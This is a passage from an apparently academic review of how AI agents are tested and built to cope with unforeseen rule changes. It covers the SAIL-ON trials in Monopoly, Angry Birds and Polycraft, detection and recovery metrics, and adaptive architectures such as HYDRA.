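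For this reason, Chollet thinks unseen levels of a known game test only local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task within a familiar range. Procgen fits this description. Its code is public, so a developer can study exactly what the level generator varies and design an agent to handle those variations.

A published benchmark also becomes less new to developers over time. WILDS has a public leaderboard, and a team that tries fifty methods on the same held-out hospital will learn something about that hospital even if no model trains on its slides. SAIL-ON's firewall guarded against this kind of leak.

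Chollet's distinction requires someone to establish what the developers knew, which is difficult when hundreds of people worked on a system. A large language model's training data may also describe something that none of its developers has heard of. That thing can't serve as a test of developer-aware generalisation because the system has already encountered it in training, even though nobody deliberately prepared the system for it.

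### Uncertainty without probabilities

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of benchmark. They use a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both drew in 1921 between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, uses "Knightian uncertainty" for outcomes that people can imagine but whose likelihood they don't know. Lehman and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include outcomes that nobody has imagined.

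Lehman and colleagues begin their argument with the standard mathematics of machine learning, which assumes a single distribution or, for agents, an unchanging environment. Nothing unforeseen can happen in a world that fits these assumptions. Researchers have relaxed them in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues argue that even then, the experimenter must still specify in advance how the world might vary.

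Meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, is one example. The researcher chooses the distribution of tasks, and after enough training, the best possible agent has practised every kind of task in it. When it meets a "new" task, it takes a few actions to identify which kind it is, then applies a solution it already has. It never needs to learn a kind of skill that it hasn't practised, so training doesn't reward the ability to do so.

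Lehman and colleagues add that training hard for the expected conditions can make an agent more fragile in others. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on normal flights, but has no reserve if something unforeseen happens. The more fragile plan would therefore score higher on a held-out test of normal flights.

Generalising from similar cases does not always help either. Suppose an agent has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps, and then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements fall in between. A neural network will still classify the mushroom as edible or deadly. Because a mistake could be fatal, the sensible choice is not to eat it, even if its features resemble those of edible species.

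Lehman and colleagues argue that people have no basis for assigning probabilities to some events. A caveman, for example, had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. They are replying to Milton Friedman, who thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Reserving a little probability for surprises, as in the dice example, would help an agent notice them, but the agent could not work out what to do next from one number for everything unforeseen.

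Lehman and colleagues base the constructive half of their argument on biological evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there. The researchers credit what they call diversify-and-filter, in which evolution keeps producing varied ways of living and unforeseen events eliminate the ones that fail. They contrast this with anticipate-and-train, the usual approach in machine learning, where developers collect all the situations they can think of, train one policy on them and deploy it.

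However, the mussels are a selected example, because people notice the species that take over a lake and rarely hear about those that died in the ballast tank. Evolution as a whole may also be robust because it discards most variants, but the owner of a single underwater vehicle needs that vehicle to survive. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take up the argument and agree that optimisation alone leaves out unknown unknowns. But their case is also largely conceptual, so it adds little evidence that a system based on evolutionary principles would cope better.

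Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that robustness to something nobody can anticipate seems impossible to measure. They suggest a few partial remedies, such as keeping many different solutions and eliminating those that fail on unusual test cases, or training language models on text in the order people wrote it, so that later text tests what the models learned from earlier text. The second idea is also a kind of held-out test, but one in which the novelty comes from historical change.

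### What broad training and unfamiliar games can cover

The case against held-out tests is weaker if a system has trained on so much that little remains new to it. Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad training data and large networks' ability to generalise produce a wide range of useful behaviour, and that many ordinary situations may not require any ability to handle the unforeseen. They wrote in January 2025 and called the failures of current models a moving target, so their examples of fragility are a poor guide to later models.

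The designers of Langley's underwater vehicle, for example, did not foresee kelp, but a language model trained on boating manuals has probably learned that weeds foul propellers and that reversing the motor sometimes clears them. For a controller built on such a model, kelp may be a familiar problem in an unexpected place. Much of what the vehicle encounters in its new region is new only to the vehicle and its designers, since sailors and oceanographers have long written about currents, murky water and volcanic vents.

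Nobody can easily check what broad training covers, so a good result on an apparently new problem may reflect either adaptation or recall. Broad training can also strengthen an assumption that has stopped being true. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of Monopoly that group Boardwalk with Park Place may keep grouping them even when the current board does not.

A more direct response is to hold out whole environments with unfamiliar rules. Chollet proposes testing agents on variants of a game that neither they nor their developers have seen. Samothrakis and colleagues want games in which the rules, rewards, actions and observations can all change abruptly. In their example, an agent trains on standard chess. The "near" test is a variant with a different board size, new pieces or a shuffled starting position, and the "far" test is poker or backgammon. The agent might see five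 to ten demonstration games, but it gets no model of the new rules.

That last condition separates the proposal from most general game-playing contests, where programs play games they were not written for. Samothrakis and colleagues object that these programs almost always have access to a model of the game. With a model, a program can simulate any move and search for good ones, so it never has to learn how the game works.

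The paper's proposed tests would not all measure structural novelty equally well. Shuffling the starting position in chess doesn't change how the pieces move, so it is closer to an unseen Procgen level than to a structural change. Poker and backgammon have very different rules from chess, but they are familiar to every large language model and almost every developer. A private variant with a newly invented rule would be a better test for such a model, even if it looked much more like ordinary chess. The paper is a proposal and reports no results for agents on these games.

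Held-out rules test something that held-out samples cannot. An agent that copes with a hundred unfamiliar rule changes has shown more than an agent that wins a hundred games on the standard board. But the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality covers only rule changes drawn from the same process, and Boult and colleagues would say that any such process defines another closed world. Lehman and colleagues make the same complaint about meta-learning.

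The sample size also shrinks, because each rule change counts as one sample no matter how many games the agent plays under it. A hundred rule changes drawn at random give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. NovGrid's eleven example novelties would give about 41 points if they had been drawn at random, but its designers picked them by hand to fill the categories of their scheme.

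## How is structural novelty tested, and why is it harder to study than a shift?

Experimenters test how an agent copes with a structural change by letting it play a game it knows, changing the game without warning, and measuring the effect on its performance. A suitable change is hard to design because the agent's designers must not know about it beforehand, and it must matter to the task while leaving the agent some way to respond. Even when a change meets these conditions, researchers have no agreed way to measure its size or difficulty.

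### A SAIL-ON trial

Holder and colleagues describe the standard SAIL-ON trial, which runs as follows:

1. Two agents train on the normal environment. One is the agent under test, which has some machinery for handling novelty. The other is the baseline, a state-of-the-art agent without such machinery.
2. The trial starts with normal instances, such as games of Monopoly or levels of *Angry Birds*, and the evaluators record each agent's results.
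3. At a point unknown to the agents, the evaluators introduce a change, which lasts until the end of the trial.
4. Both agents play on. The agent under test signals when it thinks something has changed. In the programme's final phase, it also had to report what type of novelty it had found.
5. The evaluators compare the two agents' results. They repeat the trial many times, with the change at different points.

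The baseline's results show how much the change lowers the performance of an agent that does not adapt. The tested agent's performance usually drops at first too, and the evaluators want to know whether it recovers.

In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe a similar protocol and add that evaluators should reset the agent to its original state after every trial. The agent can then learn during a trial but can't use what it learned in the next one. If it kept its memory, only its first trial with a given change would test how it handles something new.

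The programme ran trials in games and simulations, including CartPole and the first-person shooter *ViZDoom*, and on recognising images and human activities. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of these domains and a separate military one.

### The Monopoly tournaments

In Monopoly, a trial is a tournament. In an example from Kejriwal and Thomas, a tournament has 40 games and the change begins at game 10, so the agent plays 9 normal games and 31 changed ones. The game at which the change begins varies within a narrow range between tournaments. The evaluators drew on a library of about 45 to 50 class, attribute and representation novelties, with a range of expected difficulty.

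The agent plays against three opponents that follow fixed, hand-written strategies. Its score is the share of games it wins, both over all the changed games and towards the end of the tournament, when it has had time to adjust. The novelty can vary between games. For example, the simulator may draw a number from three to five at the start of each game and use that many dice.

One tournament is weak evidence because luck plays a large part in Monopoly. If an agent has an even chance of winning each game, its win rate over 31 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The evaluators therefore run several tournaments for every novelty. Later tournaments were longer, such as the 100-game ones in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021).

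Since only one player can win, the score also depends on how well the opponents cope with the change. The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* won 76% of unchanged games but 94% of games with attribute novelties of medium difficulty. It may have adapted well, or the changes may have hurt its inflexible opponents more than they hurt it. Kejriwal and Thomas found that, even without novelty, one of their hand-written agents could do worse when a second copy of it joined the game.

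### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- CDT is the fraction of correctly detected trials, in which the agent signals after the change and not before.
- FP, for false positives, is the fraction of trials in which the agent signals before the change.
- FN-CDT is the average number of instances that pass between the change and the signal, counting only correctly detected trials.

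Suppose that in 100 trials an agent signals too early in 10, never signals in 20, and signals after the change in the other 70, with an average delay of four games. Its CDT is 0.70, its FP is 0.10 and its FN-CDT is 4.

Pinto and colleagues explain why familiar measures such as accuracy don't work for novelty detection. If a trial has 10 normal levels and 100 changed ones, an agent that labels every level "novel" is right 91% of the time, although it hasn't detected anything. They tested two agents on 18 changes to *Angry Birds*, with 50 trials for each change. On one change, an agent was 93% accurate despite raising a false alarm in 16% of trials.

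Each of those trials had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones, and the agents did not know how many normal levels to expect. An agent that knew the range could ignore the game and always signal a change at level 21. If every number from 10 to 20 was equally likely, it would detect every change with no false alarms and an average delay of five levels, compared with 4.3 levels for the shortest delay among the ten results that Pinto and colleagues tabulate. Trials in which nothing changes would expose such an agent.

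An agent can also miss a change because it never encounters it. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a new Monopoly rule that requires players to build equally on every property in a colour group within a single move. The rule applied only to the green group, which is expensive to complete, and the agent sometimes went through a whole test without owning the full group, so it had no chance to discover the rule. CDT counts this as a failure, as it would if the agent had repeatedly broken the rule without noticing.

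### Measuring recovery

SAIL-ON used two ratios to measure how well an agent recovers. Novelty reaction performance, or NRP, compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before the change

Performance task improvement, or PTI, compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

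In an invented example, the baseline wins 60% of games before the change and 32% afterwards, while the agent under test wins 48% afterwards. NRP is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, so the agent reaches 80% of the baseline's win rate before the change. PTI is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60. A PTI of 0.50 would mean the two did equally well, so the agent outperforms the baseline under the new rules.

That advantage is evidence of adaptation only if the two agents were equally good beforehand. The ratios are also hard to interpret if the change does no harm or if nobody can overcome it:

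| Invented case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change does harm and the agent partly recovers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The change does no harm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The change does no harm and the agent was always stronger | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| The change does harm that no player can avoid | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

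In the second case, PTI can't show whether the agent could have adapted, because the agent didn't need to. In the third, PTI is above 0.50 although the agent has done nothing new. The baseline in these two cases resembles the CartPole agent that kept its pole up under altered gravity. In the fourth case, no agent could have done better, but the low NRP makes this one look poor.

Comparing the agent's results with its own earlier ones helps with the third case. Thai and colleagues report NRP before and after each change, using a baseline that wins 65% of games. In one set of trials, their agent's NRP was 132% before the change and 122% after. Its win rate had fallen from about 86% to 79%, but the second NRP figure alone would look like a complete success.

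Holder and colleagues also calculate the ratios separately for the first and last 10% of instances after the change, to see whether an agent improves with experience. In a Monopoly tournament with 31 changed games, 10% is only three games, so these figures mean little unless the evaluators average them over many tournaments.

"Novelty reaction performance" has at least three definitions, so comparing papers also requires checking the formula. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's result after the change by the sum of that result and the baseline's result before the change, which turns the 0.80 in the first example into 0.44. Kejriwal and Thomas use the term for the percentage change in the agent's own win rate.

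Pinto and colleagues warn that any comparison with results from before the change mixes the agent's ability with the effect of the change. They call a change a bonus if the best agents can do better than the baseline did on normal levels, a hazard if they do worse, and neutral if they do about as well. On one hazard in *Angry Birds*, an agent scored only 0.12 by their version of NRP, but it did far better than the baseline on the last ten changed levels, with a PTI-style score of 0.74.

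### Keeping the change secret

Designers who know that the fine for leaving jail will change can program their Monopoly agent to check the fine. SAIL-ON put a firewall between designers and evaluators to prevent this.

In the tests that Thai and colleagues report, the agent's designers knew nothing about the novelties, and the evaluators knew nothing about how the agent worked. Because the evaluators lacked this knowledge, they could not tailor the changes to suit or defeat a particular design, even unintentionally.

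Some information about the test novelties still reaches the designers. Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, argues that novelty detection is especially sensitive to leaks because the number of possible changes is so large, and even a small hint narrows the search. For example, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) report in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* that the evaluators told one team that any rules or attributes of the Monopoly board might change. Even this broad description suggests that the team can concentrate on the board and the rules. Scheirer recommends giving designers a separate set of practice novelties, stating clearly what counts as already known, and drawing the test from so many possible changes that nobody could prepare for most of them by hand.

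The simulator can also leak information, since an unfamiliar field in the data it sends could reveal a change before anyone has rolled the dice. Kejriwal and Thomas ask designers not to exploit such cues and admit that the evaluation depends partly on good faith.

Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Peng and colleagues report that their agent detected about 74% of the changes to Monopoly that an independent team had chosen. That team kept the missed changes secret so that the designers could not tune the agent to them. Peng and colleagues suspect that some of these changes did not matter, because the agent's win rate did not always fall, but neither they nor their readers could examine the changes. The paper gives the number of Monopoly versions tested only as n, so readers also can't calculate a margin of error.

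Holder and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers struggle to verify results obtained this way, but they consider the secrecy essential because designers can prepare for a novelty once it is published. Kejriwal and Thomas released small sets of novelties after using them, so teams could learn from their failures, and kept the rest for later tests. They also published their simulator and an example novelty generator, but not the generator used in the evaluations. Releasing used novelties lets outsiders check past results, but a library of 50 won't last long if the evaluators must replace everything they release.

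This problem is milder in research on distributional shift. Designers can also overfit to a public set of images from an unfamiliar hospital, but even if they know that its stains and scanners differ, they still have to build a model that works there. In a board game, knowing the new rule often gives them most of the solution.

### Irrelevant, impossible and crash-inducing changes

Many changes evaluators could choose would reveal little about how well an agent adapts. Thai and colleagues found that some changes, such as different prices for selling houses, hardly affected play. An agent that ignores such a change loses nothing in the game but gets a lower detection score. Boult and colleagues call this kind of change a nuisance novelty.

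A large effect does not guarantee a good test either. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) tried new Monopoly rules on a baseline agent that normally won about 69% of games against three opponents. When players received $1,000 for passing Go instead of $200, the agent's win rate fell by about a fifth. When players owed rent only if the property's owner was in jail, it fell below 0.1%. Bercasio and colleagues rated both rule changes "high viability" because the win rate changed by more than 9%.

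In their version of the game, players leave jail automatically after one turn, so the second rule eliminates almost all rent. Players would then rarely go bankrupt, and perhaps few games had a winner. If so, no strategy could have restored the agent's win rate.

The same paper includes a more informative failure in *ViZDoom*. An agent that had won 99% of its games won none out of 1,000 when every turn ended 15 degrees further left than normal. A player could allow for this, since 45-degree turns become 30 degrees to the right and 60 to the left. Both agents scored almost nothing, but only the second clearly had a way to adapt. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need to know whether any agent could do better under the new rules, which is Dannenhauer and colleagues' test of controllability. Bercasio and colleagues measured only the effect on the baseline.

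A change can also crash an agent's software. If a Monopoly program stores the eight standard colours in a fixed list, it may stop with an error when it reads "lime green". Its score then falls to zero, even if its strategy would have worked on the new board. Kejriwal and Thomas designed the simulator to make such crashes less likely, and they usually ran each agent during a trial period before the formal evaluation. It is debatable whether evaluators should always excuse a crash. If an unfamiliar sonar reading shut down an underwater vehicle's controller, the owner would lose the vehicle however good the controller's strategy was.

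### The missing measure of difficulty

Experimenters who study a loaded die can make it more biased in small steps, measure each step in bits, and predict how many rolls an agent will need to detect it. They have no comparable scale for structural changes. In Monopoly, for example, they can't rank a third kind of building, a lime-green Boardwalk and a new jail rule from smallest change to largest.

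SAIL-ON's teams graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, but the grades did not always match the results. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, the agent's win rate fell from 71% with easy class novelties to 65% with medium and 29% with hard ones. With representation novelties, it rose from 75% with easy ones to 78% with medium and 82% with hard ones. The best competing agent also did best on the hard representation novelties.

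Part of the problem may be that "difficulty" refers to several things. In their tests, Thai and colleagues called a new action easy if it was available without preconditions, medium if an agent could discover it by watching other players, and hard if it was available only in special circumstances. These grades mostly describe how hard the action is to find. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) applies the labels to both detection and adaptation, while the later paper by an overlapping team applies them only to adaptation. A change such as a third die can be easy to notice but hard to handle, and other changes can be the reverse.

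*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* therefore proposes a measure for detection alone, to avoid blaming an agent for missing a change that is intrinsically hard to spot. For adaptation, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, compare the solutions that work before and after a change. They let 50 randomly acting agents play *Angry Birds* levels for 100 attempts, with and without the novelty, and collect every sequence of actions that wins. In simplified form, the score is

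(solutions before − solutions after + total distance from old solutions to their nearest new ones) / larger number of solutions

where each distance is between 0 and 1. Suppose a change reduces the number of solutions from 100 to 60, and the 60 old solutions in the comparison are each 0.1 away from the nearest new one. The score is (40 + 6) / 100 = 0.46. Nikonova and colleagues call anything above 0.3 hard, anything above 0 and up to 0.3 medium, and the rest easy. The score can be negative because a change may create more solutions than it removes.

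Nikonova and colleagues tested 12 novelties on agents designed to handle novelty. The agents passed 39% of levels with easy novelties, 39% with medium ones and 22% with hard ones. The researchers conclude that the method predicts difficulty with high accuracy and mislabels only two novelties.

Their figures for individual novelties support a weaker conclusion, because the method seems able to identify extreme cases but not to rank the rest. Two of the medium novelties lowered the pass rate by 19 and 17 percentage points, while two of the three hard ones lowered it by only 13 and 10. The correlation between the score and the change in pass rate is about −0.7 across all 12 novelties, but about −0.26 without the novelty that lowered the pass rate most and the only one that raised it.

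It also requires random agents to find some solutions, which is realistic in *Angry Birds* but not in longer tasks. Doctor and colleagues calculate the odds for a very simple Polycraft task, walking 12 steps to a tree and breaking off some wood. With 43 possible actions at each of 13 turns, only 792 sequences succeed, about one in 2 × 10¹⁸. Random agents have almost no chance of finding one, and even less chance of making a pogo stick.

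Doctor and colleagues try to measure the complexity of the whole domain instead. They separate intrinsic complexity, which the domain has regardless of who acts in it, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its skills. Their measures are in three groups:

- Dimensionality is the size of the space of possibilities. The pogo-stick task has about 10⁶⁰ possible states.
- Sparsity is about how rare the useful possibilities are, such as the share of action sequences that reach the goal.
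- Diversity is the variety of elements or outcomes, which they measure with entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. A Monopoly game between four equal players has an entropy of 1. If one player has an 80% chance of winning and the others share the rest equally, it falls to 0.52.

These measures could help researchers compare test domains, but they depend on judgement. Doctor and colleagues concede that their diversity score for the pogo-stick task is based on a subjective description of the task. The measures also describe a domain rather than a change to it. For example, in Monopoly, changing only Boardwalk's colour changes the best strategy but not the number of spaces, players or dice.

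### Can a generator produce open-world novelty?

Experts usually invent test changes for one particular environment. Molineaux and colleagues call this ad hoc because it does not support general claims about which kinds of change an agent can handle. They want software to generate changes from a formal description of any environment, so that other researchers could repeat a study exactly and test different agents on the same change.

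Dannenhauer and colleagues built such a generator with 24 operations, including removing an action, adding a precondition and changing the probability of an event. By their estimate, a single operation can turn one standard planning problem, Data Network, into at least 1,570,323 different versions. They argue that nobody could list so many possibilities in advance, so a sample will include changes no human would have anticipated.

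Boult and colleagues reject this kind of argument because they consider a set of defined worlds, together with any list of transformations between them, a closed world by definition. They conclude that a theory that generates novelties must be incomplete. Even a generator with infinitely many outputs can leave some novelties out, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. For example, Molineaux and colleagues' language leaves out what an agent can observe, so no number of samples from it would include a robot that loses its GPS signal.

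Boult and colleagues' argument is correct, but it applies to every source of test changes. A hand-written library of 50 Monopoly rules is also a closed set, and a far smaller one. In their own CartPole experiment, they varied a short list of physical quantities. Their framework can be used to judge whether a state is novel, but an experimenter still has to find the states. They also accept that a generative model can be consistent with their framework. Their objection therefore applies to the claim that a generator covers the open world, but not to using one to run experiments.

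A rule that the evaluators' software could have listed is still unforeseen if neither the agent nor its designers have access to the list. But Dannenhauer and colleagues' generator is public, so designers can train an agent on thousands of its changes, and a new random change is then just another example of something the agent has practised. Automatic generation makes experiments easier to repeat, but the changes are unanticipated only if the generator is secret, or at least unfamiliar to the designers.

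Dannenhauer and colleagues also claim that their generator avoids human bias, but their experiment only partly supports this. They tested 136 changes to Data Network, using a filter that someone had to choose. It kept only changes that gave existing actions or events new effects, and only if those effects fitted the objects already involved. Many of the changes had little effect, a good number made the problems easier, and only a few made them slightly harder.

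Bercasio and colleagues propose a compromise in which software generates about 100 candidates and a person picks a promising one, programs it into the game, tests it on a baseline agent and revises it if necessary. This takes two to four hours per novelty, not counting the time spent describing the game formally. The method can suggest ideas that people might not have had, such as tying rent to whether the owner is in jail, but the choice among candidates still depends on human judgement. Keeping only the changes that strongly affect one baseline also makes the final set unrepresentative, so an agent's average score on it would not measure how often unforeseen changes cause trouble.

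### What generated changes can establish

Evaluators who generate a change have control that they would rarely have in the real world. If they alter one rule and leave everything else alone, the new rule must be the cause of any consistent difference in results. A single failure on a change that another agent can handle shows that the first agent relied on a false assumption. If an agent succeeds on many hidden changes, that shows it can adjust to rules that neither it nor its designers had seen.

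It is harder to say how far that success extends. Thai and colleagues' agent played at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each, but the sample of novelties was small, at just over 60. Even if the evaluators had drawn these novelties at random, an estimate of the share of novelties the agent could handle would have a 95% margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points by the usual normal approximation, or 18 by the more cautious Hoeffding's inequality.

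A simulator may leave out the feature that causes trouble outside it. Doctor and colleagues describe a control system for underwater vehicles developed in a simulation where every change in the sensor readings meant a change in the world. In the sea, many different readings can correspond to the same situation. A system not designed for this tends to report repeated discrepancies and can get stuck making new plans while the vehicle freezes or drifts off course. The developers had to simplify the sensor data before the planner could work at sea. A generator that altered only the simulator's objects and rules would not have exposed the problem, because the simulated sensors would have remained as reliable as before.

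## How well have agents built for novelty coped?

Agents built to handle novelty have often recovered within a few games when a change altered a quantity already in their model, such as a weight, a price or the strength of gravity. They have done less well when recovery required a new way of acting. Most of the evidence comes from research connected with SAIL-ON, and nearly all of it from games in which software identified the objects for the agent.

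### Monitoring, diagnosis and repair

Most of these agents divide the work roughly as Langley proposed, into performing, monitoring, diagnosing and repairing. The agent plans with an explicit model of its world and uses the same model to predict what it should observe if the plan works. When its observations differ too much from the predictions, the agent looks for a change that would have made the model predict what happened. It then plans again with the revised model.

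Suppose a cart moves less than expected after a push. The cart may have become heavier, or the push weaker. The agent can test each explanation by changing its model to match and simulating the push again. Making the cart ten times heavier or the push ten times weaker would reduce the cart's movement by almost the same amount, so the agent may not be able to tell them apart from a short record. But either change to the model would probably be accurate enough for planning the next few pushes.

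Because the model has separate parts, the agent can repair one without changing the rest, which is the main advantage of this design. If only the cart's mass has changed, everything the agent knows about gravity and the pole still applies. The main difficulty is choosing how large a discrepancy should trigger a repair. If the threshold is too low, noise triggers needless repairs, and if it is too high, the agent misses real changes.

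### Re-estimating known quantities

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) applied this design in HYDRA, a system described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. HYDRA's models use PDDL+, a formal language for planning problems that covers the agent's actions as well as events and processes outside its control. In *Angry Birds*, for example, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event.

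HYDRA's central monitor calculates an inconsistency score, C:

C = (1/n) × sum over steps i of γ^i × (distance between observed state i and predicted state i)

Here n is the number of steps. Small errors accumulate over time, so γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the observed states are 0, 0.01 and 0.03 away from the predicted ones. C is (0 + 0.009 + 0.0243) / 3, or about 0.011. In CartPole++, a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions, the threshold is 0.009, so this value of C would trigger a repair.

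The designers give HYDRA a list of quantities that it may alter and a fixed step size for each. The repair then works as follows:

1. HYDRA starts from the unaltered model and makes every possible one-step alteration, such as adding 1 to the cart's mass.
2. It replays its recent actions in each altered model and calculates C.
3. It ranks the candidates by a combination of C and the number of steps, which favours simple repairs.
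4. It takes the best candidate, tries adding one more step to it in every possible way, and continues until C falls below the threshold.

When the researchers increased the cart's mass from 1 to 10, one repair HYDRA found added 9 to the mass and changed nothing else, which reduced C to 0.0068. A faster version of the search changes only one quantity per repair, in one direction. CartPole++ has 14 adjustable quantities, so this version has at most 252 repairs of up to nine steps to consider, compared with about 50 million if it could mix quantities. The full search examines only a small fraction of the 50 million, but it took 19 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the faster version.

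Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two versions of a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning agent. One version had stopped learning and the other kept learning. In each of ten trials, the cart became ten times heavier after seven episodes. The planners' scores fell to about 40% of the maximum, and the networks' scores fell to about 20%. HYDRA returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes, while the network that kept learning had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes.

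This comparison favours HYDRA, because its designers wrote the physics into the model and made the cart's mass adjustable, while the network had no such help. The result shows how valuable a nearly correct model is, but not how an agent would get one.

Doubling the strength of the push cut the planners' scores by 80 to 90%, although Boult and colleagues' CartPole agent had coped with reasonable changes to the push without adapting. That agent may have done better because it chose a new action after every push, whereas HYDRA plans up to 200 steps at once, so its errors can accumulate. HYDRA recovered within a couple of episodes by estimating the new push at 20 or 21 newtons, close to the true value of 20. With a push four times as strong, HYDRA's first repair was sometimes wrong, but it corrected the mistake in later episodes.

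Changes to gravity had less effect. When gravity roughly doubled, from 9.81 to 20, Mohan and colleagues saw no significant drop in performance, and HYDRA attempted no repair. At 80, the cart became uncontrollable, but HYDRA kept trying to repair its model because it has no way to detect that a problem is unsolvable.

Recovery was slower in *Angry Birds*, where HYDRA's model is less accurate. After an increase in gravity made the birds fall short, the agent needed about 20 episodes to regain its earlier performance, with large differences between the five trials. In the Polycraft task of making a pogo stick, the researchers made trees yield two to five times as many logs. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 because it needed fewer actions. A monitor that detected only failures would have missed this helpful change.

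HYDRA also has a monitor that compares the reward for each shot in *Angry Birds* with a neural network's prediction. Its usefulness depended on whether the change affected the score. When gravity stopped acting on the birds, its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. For new objects it was about 0.53. A separate monitor for unfamiliar objects caught most new objects but mistook an orange bird for a red one, which did little harm because the agent could still play with the orange bird.

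Some changes require an agent to reorder its tasks rather than change its model. In one altered level, hitting the lower of two pigs made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the upper pig. HYDRA normally aimed at the lower pig first, so it could no longer win. A version that moved failed tasks to the end of its list learned to shoot the upper pig first. It still lost many games because it hit that pig only about half the time.

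HYDRA's repair search can only change numbers. It cannot add a condition to an action, give an action a new effect or create a new kind of event, although Mohan and colleagues planned to extend it to make such changes. HYDRA recovers by re-estimating quantities already in its model, so by the practical test at the end of the third section, its best results involve changes that are effectively distributional shifts for it. The same changes may be structural for the Q-network, which has no separate quantity for the cart's mass.

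### When an action stops working

An agent needs more than new numbers if a familiar action no longer does what it did. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, designed an agent for such cases and tested it on the pogo-stick task. "Neurosymbolic" means that it combines explicit facts and rules with neural networks. For every action, it stores the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that should follow. What it does about a failure depends on which of these expectations was wrong:

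- If a condition unexpectedly doesn't hold, perhaps because a rival has taken the wood, the agent corrects its facts and plans again.
- If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent rewrites the list of effects and plans again.
- If an action has no effect at all, the agent may repeat it, look for a condition that it has missed, or try related actions and objects.
- If all of this fails, a reinforcement learner can practise until it finds another way to produce the missing effect.

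For example, the agent may find that it can no longer break a tree with its bare hands. It knows that breaking diamond ore requires a tool, so it tries holding a tool. This repair adds a condition to an action, which HYDRA's search cannot do.

The agent can still miss simple solutions. In one altered game, it could no longer collect rubber from a tap on a tree and had to break the tap instead. It already knew how to break things, but to keep the search manageable, the designers had let it try related actions only when a single object was involved. Collecting rubber involves both a tap and a tree, so the agent usually gave up. On the rare occasions when a rival player chopped down the tree first, the agent broke the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly received rubber and updated its model.

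The reinforcement learner sometimes found solutions the designers had not expected. When a new species of birch yielded no rubber, it learned to destroy every birch in sight, so the planner could choose only oaks, which still yielded rubber. Goel and colleagues also tested the learner separately on four changes they had designed to defeat the rest of the system. It raised the share of completed tasks from between 0% and 5% to between 10% and 59%.

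The full evaluation used 288 novelties, with three tournaments of 50 episodes for each. After a change, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks without the learner and 66.6% with it. The evaluators' comparison agent, a planner with no way of handling novelty, had scored within 15% of the tested agents before the changes but did significantly worse afterwards. But the designers knew 216 of the novelties during development. The published averages combine these with the 72 concealed ones, so they don't show how well the agent handled changes its designers had never seen.

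### Choosing among explanations

Even a change that is easy to detect can have many possible explanations. If Boardwalk costs $800 instead of $400, prices might have doubled only for Boardwalk or for every property on the board, and rents might have doubled too.

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a search for small changes to a computer program. The system, also called Coltrane, models the game as a program that describes how one state leads to the next. When an observation contradicts the model, Coltrane generates altered versions of the program that would explain it. It then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating ways the game could continue. The rules of thumb that guide the tree search adjust automatically to the altered model.

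*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, an earlier paper by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes the search for explanations in more detail. Coltrane combines each group of properties that might be affected with each group of amounts. For example, four groups of properties (Boardwalk, its colour group, its side of the board and the whole board) and three groups of amounts (the purchase price, the price and rents, and all amounts) would give 12 hypotheses. If someone then buys Park Place at the usual $350, only the three hypotheses limited to Boardwalk remain possible.

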